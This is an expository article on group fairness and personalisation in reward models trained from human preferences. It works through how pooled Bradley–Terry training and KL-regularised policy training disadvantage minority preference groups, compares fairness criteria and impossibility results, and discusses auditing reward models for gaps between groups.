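# Group fairness and personalisation in reward models learned from human preferences

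## Reward models, groups of users, and what averaging does to a minority

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people prefer that response. Developers train reward models on people's choices between responses, then use the scores to train the language models behind chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters are the people whose choices serve as training data, and users are the people the finished chatbot serves, whether or not they were also raters.

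Raters disagree about length and tone as well as politics and religion, but an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score for everyone. If that score predicts some people's preferences badly, a chatbot trained on it will tend to serve those people badly. Research on group fairness measures such gaps between groups and tries to close them, while research on personalisation makes the score depend on the individual user. Researchers disagree about whether fitting a model to each person also makes it fair to every group, and the reasons begin with how a reward model turns many people's choices into one number.

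### From choices to scores

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first fine-tune it on good examples of the task, such as well-written answers to questions, and keep a copy as the reference model. They then show raters pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset for which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the responses of 21 language models. In response to a question about who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The rater preferred the second answer. Averaging over raters does little harm on a question like this one, but it can cause problems on prompts where people want different things.

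To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing.

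Training consists in finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected, developers minimise the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

an average over all the comparisons in the dataset. The loss is small where the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large where the order is reversed.

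This formula does not record who made a comparison. Each comparison counts once, so a group's influence on the scores depends on how many it contributed. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that if group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the data and prefers $y_1$ with probability $p_u$, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals $\sum_u \eta_u p_u$, the average of the groups' probabilities weighted by their shares. They also derive a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward model and the one a group would have on its own. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

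### From scores to a policy

The last step is to train the language model on the scores. In this role the language model is a policy, that is, a probability distribution $\pi$ over the responses to a prompt. Developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Because reward models are imperfect, some responses score well without being good, and the penalty limits the policy's drift towards them. It also preserves some variety in the responses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic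 Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a pair of responses on which raters split 51 to 49. Without the penalty, the best policy gives the majority's response every time.

With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by a small $\beta$ magnifies every difference in score. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) restates the result in terms of votes for the case of two responses. If a proportion $p$ of raters prefers a response, the policy gives it a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. Typical values of $\beta$ lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' proportions to a power between 10 and 100.

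### An 80/20 example

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. Group A makes 80% of the comparisons and prefers response 1 with probability 0.9. Group B makes the other 20% and prefers response 1 with probability 0.1. In the pooled data, raters choose response 1 at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The Bradley–Terry model fits that rate exactly with a score gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05.

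The reward model therefore ranks response 1 first for everybody. That ranking matches 90% of A's choices and 10% of B's. The figure for B is the minority accuracy, the share of a minority's comparisons that the reward model ranks as the minority did. Overall accuracy is 74%, and a developer who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect that the model was wrong about 90% of B's choices. The pooled data would not reveal the problem either, because a population without groups, in which each person preferred response 1 with probability 0.74, would produce the same preference rate, score gap and loss. Distinguishing between these two populations requires a record of who made each choice.

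Suppose a policy is trained on these scores with a KL weight of 0.2 and a reference model that gives the two responses equally often. The odds on response 1 are (0.74/0.26)⁵, or about 187 to 1, so the policy gives it 99.5% of the time. At a weight of 0.1, this rises to 99.997%. If B had trained a reward model on its own choices alone, the same procedure would have given its members response 2 almost every time. Under the pooled model, they get it about once in 188 tries. The minority had already lost most of its influence when the scores came out at 74 to 26, and policy training removes nearly all of the rest.

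Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, and they stress that a better reward model would not prevent it. Even when the scores represent the raters' preferences perfectly, the policy reproduces those preferences only if $\beta$ equals 1 and the reference model is uniform. Real reference models are far from uniform. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, an open language model, the reference probability of one response relative to the other was often close to 0 or 1, perhaps because longer texts have much lower probabilities. A non-uniform reference model can also hurt a majority. If the reference model in the example gave response 1 only 20% of the time, a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ would give it 42% of the time, although 74% of choices favour it. Stopping the training early reduces the effect, but training still moves the policy towards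 the wrong distribution.

74% may not be the right target, however. Slocum and colleagues report a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, and say that much of it is probably random error. Where it is, increasing the majority's lead removes noise, as a majority vote would. The objection to averaging therefore applies only to the extent that dissenting ratings reflect real preferences.

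Experiments support the arithmetic, though most so far have used simulated raters. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters, mixed the groups in different proportions, and trained a single reward model on each mixture.

| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
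| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Minority accuracy drops below 50% once the majority is twice as large. Yet overall accuracy on a test set with the same mix of people as the training data would barely decline between the first row and the last. Minority accuracy falls to 42%, compared with 10% in the worked example, presumably because these two groups agreed on many pairs. Otherwise, one model could hardly have reached nearly 70% accuracy for both. Chakraborty and colleagues also used a reward model trained on an 80/20 mixture to train a version of GPT-2. Four fifths of the data reflected a preference for positive film reviews and one fifth a preference for short ones. The trained model wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority.

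Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report a similar gap, with accuracy of 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% and 41.2% for the other two. Their study is weaker evidence because its 60 raters were simulated and split into three groups of 20, so the "majority" was no larger than either minority, and because the reward model's overall accuracy of 46.9% was worse than guessing.

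### Three things called a group

Groups A and B each consist of people who make the same choices. Much of the literature on fairness uses "group" differently, and the word has at least three meanings.

A demographic group is a set of raters or users who share a trait such as age, sex, ethnicity or religion. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, group people by occupation, comparing physicists, economists and members of six other disciplines. A preference group is a set of people who tend to make the same choices, whatever their traits. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, count someone as a minority user when the majority vote matches fewer than half of that person's choices. Fairness can also concern the people a text describes. One item in BBQ, a benchmark of stereotypes, describes a Christian and a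 Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks which one planted the bomb. If nothing in the story settles the question, a reward model that scores "the Muslim" highest is unfair to Muslims as subjects of the text, regardless of who the raters and users were.

A model can be fair to groups in one of these senses and unfair in another. Suppose that women make up half of A and half of B. The pooled reward model then matches 74% of women's choices and 74% of men's, but it still matches 90% of choices in one preference group and 10% in the other. Or suppose that raters of every religion slightly prefer a response that repeats a stereotype. A reward model could predict all of them equally well, and by doing so it would reward the stereotype.

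Actual reward models show the same separation. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of demographic groups in surveys, and also tested the models for stereotypes. The models favoured much the same demographic groups on opinions, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models, but showed no common pattern on stereotypes. Pythia-7B was closest to the overall opinion of PRISM's participants but was not among the best performers on BBQ. UltraRM was among the best on BBQ but consistently preferred the stereotyped sentence on another benchmark, StereoSet. These models date from 2023 and their individual results have aged, but the lesson that a good result on one test does not carry over to another does not depend on them.

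Demographic groups may be a poor stand-in for preference groups, even though traits are easier to record than tastes. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how 2,614 individual people had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, but specifying the individual rater improved them far more. The gain from traits came mainly from raters with a unique combination of them, which let the model identify the individual. Traits barely improved predictions for people absent from the training data. Rating single texts differs somewhat from choosing between chatbot responses, but the results suggest that a reward model could pass a fairness check by sex or ethnicity and still fail many people who have only their preferences in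 common.

### Why personalisation looks like the cure

The harm in the 80/20 example comes from using one score for two groups, so the obvious fix is to let the score depend on the user as well as the response. A personalised reward model can rank response 1 first for members of A and response 2 first for members of B, so the groups' choices need not cancel out. How far this happens in practice is disputed. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that personalised reward models are still less accurate for people with rare preferences, which they attribute to common preferences still dominating the loss. On a benchmark with simulated users, a model trained on the plain Bradley–Terry loss ranked 57% of the minority's comparisons correctly, while three personalised methods ranged from 34% to 70%. Dong and colleagues report that personalisation can also lower results on safety and reasoning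 benchmarks by up to 20%.

Gains from personalisation have been small with real people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 returning PRISM participants compare four models blind. Participants picked the model tuned to their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials and the one tuned to everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5%, where chance would give 25%. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) predicted held-out choices in PRISM. Personal information added at most 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 1.11 points from a stronger model of the pooled data. They did find stable differences between people, especially in how much each person valued response length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those differences well. The small gain may therefore reflect a lack of data about each participant more than similarity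 between participants.

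## Choosing a fairness criterion

In the 80/20 example, the pooled reward model matches 90% of A's choices and 10% of B's. Most people would call that unfair, though perhaps for different reasons. One person might object that the model is right more often for A than for B, while another might object only that B's members almost never get the response they want. Researchers have turned these and several other complaints into formulas. A model can satisfy one formula and fail another badly, so a developer has to choose between them before measuring or training a model.

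### Criteria for the reward model

Most criteria for reward models are parity constraints, which require some statistic to be nearly equal across groups. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, give the general form. If $q_g$ is the statistic for group $g$, the constraint is

$$\max_{g,h}\,|q_g - q_h| \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. What remains is to decide which statistic to use.

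Song and colleagues use the average score. They require that

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{X_g}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{X_h}[r(x,y)]\,\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $X_g$ is the distribution of prompts and responses that belong to group $g$. This suits groups that ask different questions, as physicists and economists do, and it needs no record of anyone's choices. It does assume that the responses are equally good in every group, since otherwise a gap in scores could reflect a gap in quality. Song and colleagues try to secure this by scoring abstracts that experts wrote for their own papers.

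Even if the abstracts are equally good, a developer could add 5 to every score on physics prompts. This would raise the physicists' average by 5 without changing any ranking or the best policy, because only differences between scores for the same prompt matter. Equal average reward therefore matters mainly when someone uses the level of a score, for example to discard responses below a threshold.

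Equal accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on rankings. A group's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g = P\big(r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \mid g\big),$$

the share of its comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher, and the criterion requires this share to be nearly the same for every group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) lists it among the standard criteria for classifiers, under the name "overall accuracy equality". It detects the failure in the 80/20 example immediately. Its weakness is that it counts a mistake about a near tie as heavily as a mistake about a strong preference.

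Choi and colleagues use a softer version, the average probability that the model gives to the response the rater chose. They call equality of this average across groups demographic parity, which can mislead readers who know the term from elsewhere. In lending, demographic parity means approving the same share of applicants from each group, whether or not the approvals are correct. Choi and colleagues' criterion does measure correctness, because it treats the rater's choice as the correct response.

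Calibration within groups concerns the model's stated probabilities. Let $\hat p$ be the probability that the model gives to the first response in a pair. Calibration requires that, for every group $g$ and every value $v$,

$$P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \hat p = v,\; g\big) = v.$$

If the model predicts a 70% chance that a group's members will choose a particular response in each of a thousand comparisons, they should choose that response in about 700 of them. The pooled model in the 80/20 example gives response 1 a 74% chance, which is correct for the population as a whole but not for either group. The size of the error matters because policy training magnifies the gaps between scores.

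Calibration also gives a minority some protection. If a model is calibrated for a minority group B, then B's members choose the response it ranks first at least half the time, so its accuracy for them cannot fall below 50%. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves a general version of this result, that a yes-or-no classifier can come from calibrated scores and a cutoff only if its predictions are right often enough within each group. But a calibrated model can still be useless. If the responses are shown in random order, a model that always predicts a 50% chance that the first one shown is preferred is calibrated for every group.

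The last of these criteria allows for differences that have an acceptable explanation. Choi and colleagues separate a sensitive attribute $S$, such as gender, from a permitted attribute $U$, such as age. An educational chatbot may reasonably adjust its advice to a student's age but not to the student's gender. The requirement is that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p_w \mid S=i,\,U=k\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\hat p_w \mid S=j,\,U=k\big] \quad \text{for all } i, j, k,$$

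where $\hat p_w$ is the probability given to the chosen response. Suppose a model is right about 80% of adults' choices and 60% of children's, whatever their gender. If three quarters of the female raters are adults and three quarters of the male raters are children, the model is right about 75% of women's and girls' choices and 65% of men's and boys'. It fails equal accuracy by ten points and passes the conditional test exactly. Whether it deserves to pass depends on whether age really is an acceptable reason for a worse service, and no statistic can settle that. Choi and colleagues call the criterion counterfactual fairness, although that name usually belongs to a causal question: would the prediction have been different if the same person had belonged to another group?

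### Criteria for the policy

Users interact with the policy rather than the reward model, so let $W_g$ be the average welfare that a policy gives to members of group $g$, and let $\eta_g$ now be the group's share of users. This can differ from the group's share of ratings, and a developer who confuses the two will favour groups that are overrepresented in the ratings.

Suppose 80% of users (group A) value only response 1 and the other 20% (group B) value only response 2. A user's welfare is 1 if they get the response they value and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives response 1 with probability $p$, group A's welfare is $p$ and group B's is $1-p$. The usual criteria then lead to three different policies.

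| Criterion | Rule | $p$ | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | Maximise $\sum_g \eta_g W_g$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Maximin | Maximise $\min_g W_g$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Weighted Nash product | Maximise $\prod_g W_g^{\eta_g}$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Proportional shares | Give group $g$'s response with probability $\eta_g$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

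Average welfare gives a gain the same weight whoever receives it. It is also what a self-interested person would choose to maximise before finding out which user they would be. Here the average is $0.2 + 0.6p$, so the policy that maximises it ignores B completely. That may be tolerable on a single prompt, but if B is outvoted on every prompt where the groups disagree, its members never get their way.

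Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues adopt it from the egalitarian tradition in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. It guarantees that no group is sacrificed to raise the average, but it doesn't account for group size. If B made up 1% of users instead of 20%, maximin would still give $p = 0.5$, and 99% of people would get what they wanted only half the time for the sake of the other 1%. The result also depends heavily on who counts as a group, since any handful of people with unusual tastes could get half the responses tailored to them if they were listed as a separate group.

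The Nash product multiplies the groups' welfares together, with each raised to the power of the group's share. In the example it is $p^{0.8}(1-p)^{0.2}$, which is highest where $0.8/p = 0.2/(1-p)$, at $p = 0.8$. The product is zero if any group gets nothing, so maximising it never leaves a minority with nothing. The exponents give larger groups more weight, and without them the best choice would be $p = 0.5$ again. The units used to measure each group's welfare do not affect the choice. Assuming that B's members care ten times as much about their response would move the choice that maximises average welfare from $p = 1$ to $p = 0$, but the Nash choice would stay at $p = 0.8$. This is useful because people's choices between responses give little evidence of whose wishes are stronger.

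Proportional shares are easier to explain to the public because a fifth of the users get their way a fifth of the time. In this example the rule agrees with the Nash product, but the two differ if we add a third response, a compromise worth 0.7 to everybody. A proportional lottery between the groups' favourite responses still gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The Nash product is now highest when the policy gives response 1 a third of the time and the compromise otherwise, which leaves A at 0.8 and raises B to about 0.47. Maximin always chooses the compromise, and average welfare still always chooses response 1. Proportional shares can therefore miss a policy that is better for the minority and no worse for the majority.

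Moving from that lottery to the compromise mixture is a Pareto improvement. Zhao and colleagues define one relative to a baseline policy or model: no group's welfare falls, and at least one group's rises,

$$W_g \ge W_g^{\text{base}} \;\text{ for all } g, \qquad W_{h} > W_{h}^{\text{base}} \;\text{ for some } h.$$

The Pareto criterion's main strength is that few people would object to a Pareto improvement. But it often gives no guidance. With only two responses, every value of $p$ is efficient, since any change that helps one group hurts the other. The criterion also favours the policy a developer starts with. If that policy has $p = 1$, no shared policy that gives B anything counts as a Pareto improvement.

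A policy that knows each user's type can give response 1 to A and response 2 to B, so that everyone's welfare is 1. This is a Pareto improvement on every value of $p$, and all the welfare criteria favour it. They conflicted because both groups had to be given the same policy. This result depends on knowing the types. Suppose the policy identifies 90% of A's members correctly and 60% of B's. Welfare is then 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, which is better for both groups than $p = 0.8$. Compared with $p = 1$, average welfare rises from 0.80 to 0.84, but A's welfare falls from 1 to 0.9. Personalisation can therefore raise the average without being a Pareto improvement.

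### Criteria for individuals

Group averages can conceal people whom a model serves badly, so some criteria do without groups. The best known is individual fairness, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on whose preferences a model should learn, states it as

$$d(x_i, x_j) \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; d\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big) \le \delta(\epsilon),$$

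where $x_i$ describes a person, $f(x_i)$ is how the system treats that person, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $\delta$ never decreases as $\epsilon$ grows. In other words, similar people should get similar treatment. The criterion gives every individual grounds for complaint, including people who belong to no recognised group.

The difficulty is choosing the distance between users. A policy with $p = 1$ treats all users identically, so it satisfies the formula under any distance, even though B gets nothing. A personalised policy gives different responses to two users of the same age, sex and education if their tastes differ. It satisfies the formula if taste counts as a relevant difference, but may violate it otherwise. Someone has to decide which differences are relevant, and the formula only applies that decision consistently. A related criterion, envy-freeness, requires that no user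 prefers another user's treatment to their own.

Individual fairness can also conflict with parity between groups. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a conference that assigns reviewers to papers. Small fields have few expert reviewers, so if the organisers match reviewers to topics in the same way for every paper, papers from small fields get weaker reviewers on average. If the organisers equalise the averages instead, papers with similar topics may get reviewers of different quality because they come from different fields. Developers of a reward model could face the same choice when a group mostly asks about subjects on which few people have supplied ratings.

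Another approach is to measure how unevenly accuracy is spread over users. If $a_u$ is the model's accuracy for user $u$, $n$ is the number of users, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the users' accuracies, Zhao and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_u \sum_v |a_u - a_v|}{2 n^2 \mu}, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference in accuracy between two users picked at random, divided by the mean accuracy. The coefficient of variation (CV) gives more weight to users far from the mean. Both are zero when the model is equally accurate for everyone, and neither requires assigning users to groups.

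They also do not show which users are badly served. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues fit a straight line to users' accuracy as a function of their support rate. On one of their two benchmarks, the support rate is the share of other users who agree with a person's choices, averaged over those choices. A steep slope means that the model is worse for people with rare preferences. The slope and the Gini coefficient can disagree. On that benchmark, a reward model trained on the plain Bradley–Terry loss had a Gini coefficient of 0.102 and a slope of 0.77. Variational preference learning, a personalised method, had a Gini coefficient of 0.117 and a slope of 0.74, so its accuracy was less even across users but depended slightly less on how common their preferences were.

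Small samples inflate the Gini coefficient and the CV. The same benchmark has 20 test comparisons per user. If a model's true accuracy were 88.65% for every user, sampling noise alone would produce a CV of about 0.08. The most accurate model in the experiment had that overall accuracy and a CV of 0.133, so a good part of the apparent inequality may be noise. Comparing methods on the same test set is safer than treating any single value as a measure of unfairness.

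### How equality can mean levelling down

Suppose a personalised reward model is given each user's group, A or B, but A's choices are easier to predict. The best possible model ranks 95% of A's comparisons correctly and 75% of B's. B's members may be less consistent, or their choices may depend on things the model cannot observe. Equal accuracy is then possible only at 75% or below. To achieve it, a developer would have to make the model worse for A, for example by reversing about 22% of its rankings for A at random. B would gain nothing, and with an 80/20 population overall accuracy would fall from 91% to 75%. Yet the result would count as an improvement on all three measures, with the accuracy gap falling from 20 percentage points to 0, the Gini coefficient from 0.035 to 0, and the CV from 0.088 to 0.

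Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They describe an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can catch more of the missed cases by moving Black patients whose results are uncertain from low to high risk, until further changes would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can still close it by moving white patients from high to low risk, but then more of their cancers go undetected and no Black patient is better off.

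Developers can achieve parity by making one group worse off without intending to, because a parity constraint restricts the difference between groups but not the level of performance. A test that detects every cancer and one that detects none both satisfy it. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the constraint, and the way to meet it with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain predictions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also point out that researchers commonly report only the gap between groups, which hides the loss.

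A loss to the better-off group is levelling down only if the other group gains nothing, and Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection applies only to such losses. In the $p$ example, moving from $p = 1$ to $p = 0.5$ halves A's welfare but raises B's by the same amount. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is debatable, since A is four times as large. Distinguishing the two cases requires both groups' figures before and after the change.

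Their alternative is to set a minimum for every group. The Stanford chapter writes this as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathrm{Utility}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_g \mathrm{Quality}_g(\theta) \ge \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. With a minimum of 75%, the reward model above passes without any harm to A. With a minimum of 80%, no model passes, so the developer needs some idea of what is achievable. Maximin alone does not rule levelling down out, because the worst-off group has 75% either way. A tie-breaking rule that then looks at the next-worst-off group does, and so does the Pareto criterion.

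Developers can also compare each group's outcome with the best that a model could do for that group. Chakraborty and colleagues define an alignment gap as the value to a group of the policy trained on its own reward model, minus the value to it of the policy it actually gets. Distortion, a measure from voting theory, uses a ratio instead of a difference. By this standard, neither A at 95% nor B at 75% has lost anything. But the 75% is a ceiling only for the data and methods at hand. If developers collected too few ratings from B, comparing B with its own best model would excuse that neglect. That is a good reason to keep reporting the raw gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures for diagnosis but object to using them to select models.

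One argument for levelling down on purpose is that it could break a feedback loop. People whom a system serves well use it more and so supply more data, which improves it further for them. The remedies listed in the Stanford chapter include capping quality for advantaged groups until the others catch up. They also include collecting a minimum amount of data from every group, which addresses the same problem without making the service worse for anybody. A cap would be hard to defend unless this kind of data collection had failed.

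### Whether the classical impossibility results carry over

Two well-known theorems limit which fairness criteria can be satisfied at once. Both followed a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race.

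Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, here the proportion who reoffend. Let PPV be the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, FPR the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and FNR the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

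In the data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups. By the formula, its FPR would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. When base rates differ, a tool cannot have both equal PPV (predictive parity) and equal error rates across groups unless it makes no false alarms.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They require calibration within groups and two balance conditions: people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. Call these averages $y$ and $x$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

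$$(1-b)\,x + b\,y = b.$$

Each group gives one such equation. If the base rates differ, the two lines cross only at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and there is no contradiction.

For a reward model, each case is a comparison, and a "positive" case can be one in which the rater chose the first response in the pair. The order is arbitrary, so a developer can shuffle each stored pair at random after the ratings are in. Every group will then have chosen the first response half the time, whatever its members like. The base rate is one half in every group, and both equations become $x + y = 1$. Chouldechova's conflict also disappears. If a model's rankings do not depend on the order and are right in a proportion $a$ of a group's comparisons, its PPV for that group is $a$ and both error rates are $1-a$. Predictive parity and equal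 error rates are therefore both equivalent to equal accuracy across groups.

The theorems thus do not rule out a fair reward model, but fairness may still reduce accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues treat equal base rates as a separate case, in which a fair set of scores always exists because one can give everybody the same score. But the most accurate scores usually violate the balance conditions, and any other scores are less accurate. For example, if group A's choices are 95% predictable and group B's are 75% predictable, a calibrated model gives A's chosen responses an average probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and B's an average of 0.625. If 0.625 is the best that a model can do for B, the model must become less informative about A to satisfy balance.

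In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show how to do that while preserving calibration. Their method replaces the predictions for randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. For a reward model, this means scoring the two responses as a tie. In the example, 69% of A's comparisons would have to become ties. If a tie counts as half right, A's accuracy would drop to 64%, below B's 75%. Reversing 22% of A's rankings and reporting 75% confidence would satisfy the same conditions with a smaller loss of accuracy, but would still lower A's accuracy to B's level. Pleiss and colleagues call their solution unsatisfactory and suggest that in practice it may be better to pursue either calibration or equal error rates.

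Shuffling also helps only when the labels refer to position. Suppose every pair contains one answer and one refusal, and group A prefers the refusal 60% of the time while group B prefers it 30% of the time. An auditor might reasonably check whether the model wrongly predicts a preference for refusals equally often in both groups. A positive label then means that the rater preferred the refusal, so the base rates are 60% and 30%, and the theorems apply in full. They also apply in full to data in which people approve or disapprove of single responses, if some groups approve more readily than others.

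A shared reward model faces another obstacle, unrelated to base rates. An ordinary reward model has no information about the rater, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues allow scores to depend on information that reveals a person's group. In the 80/20 example, whichever response a shared model ranks first, it is right 90% of the time for one group and 10% for the other. It can be equally accurate for both groups, or calibrated for both, only if it scores the two responses equally. If the reference model gives the responses equally often, the resulting policy would too, as maximin did in the $p$ example. A model given each rater's group could be right 90% of the time for both groups, and would satisfy calibration, both balance conditions and equal accuracy without predicting anyone perfectly.

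## Measuring whether an existing reward model treats groups differently

Anyone who can run a reward model can audit it for group fairness without retraining it. The auditor chooses groups to compare, prompts and responses to score, and a statistic to measure the gap between groups, then uses a significance test to check whether chance could explain the gap. If it could not, the auditor still has to look for causes other than unfairness, such as longer texts in one group's sample. The choice of statistic needs the most care, because a model can show a large gap on some statistics without serving any group worse.

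### Average scores in eight academic fields

Song and colleagues tested whether average reward was equal across eight academic fields: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, systems science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. For each field they collected 2,000 papers from a public preprint archive, leaving out papers that belonged to more than one field. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's own abstract.

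None of the eight reward models tested in the paper met the criterion. Analysis of variance compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. Its F-statistic is about 1 when the groups do not differ, and it was at least 70 for every model. A follow-up test on each of the 28 pairs of fields found significant differences in at least 23 pairs for every model. The paper also reports a normalised gap, which is the highest field average minus the lowest, divided by the overall average. The table shows these results next to each model's position on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. The share of variance, calculated here from F and the sample size, is the proportion of the variation in scores that the fields account for.

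| Reward model | RewardBench rank | F-statistic | Share of variance | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2 | 70 | 3% | 10% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 8 | 135 | 6% | 82% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 16 | 156 | 6% | 40% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 12 | 233 | 9% | −112% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 270 | 11% | 111% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b | 19 | 385 | 14% | 263% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 428 | 16% | 12% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 518 | 18% | 87% |

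Song and colleagues suggested that better reward models are also fairer, because the two best models on RewardBench had the smallest normalised gaps. They also found that five of the other seven models favoured much the same fields as Nemotron, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99, and took this as a sign of a bias that comes from shared training data and methods.

### Why averages across prompts can mislead

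The significance tests are a poor guide to the size of the gaps. With 16,000 abstracts, an F-statistic of about 2 is significant, even though the fields then account for less than 0.1% of the variation in scores. In the pairwise test, two fields differ significantly once their averages are about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The gaps that Song and colleagues found are much larger, accounting for 3% to 18% of the variation, so the large sample does not explain them. The more serious doubt is whether the scores measure anything that matters to users.

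Most reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so training does not determine how far all the scores for one prompt are shifted up or down. When two groups have different prompts, their average scores can therefore differ by any amount, whatever the raters chose. A model could rank every pair of physics abstracts and every pair of economics abstracts correctly and still fail this audit.

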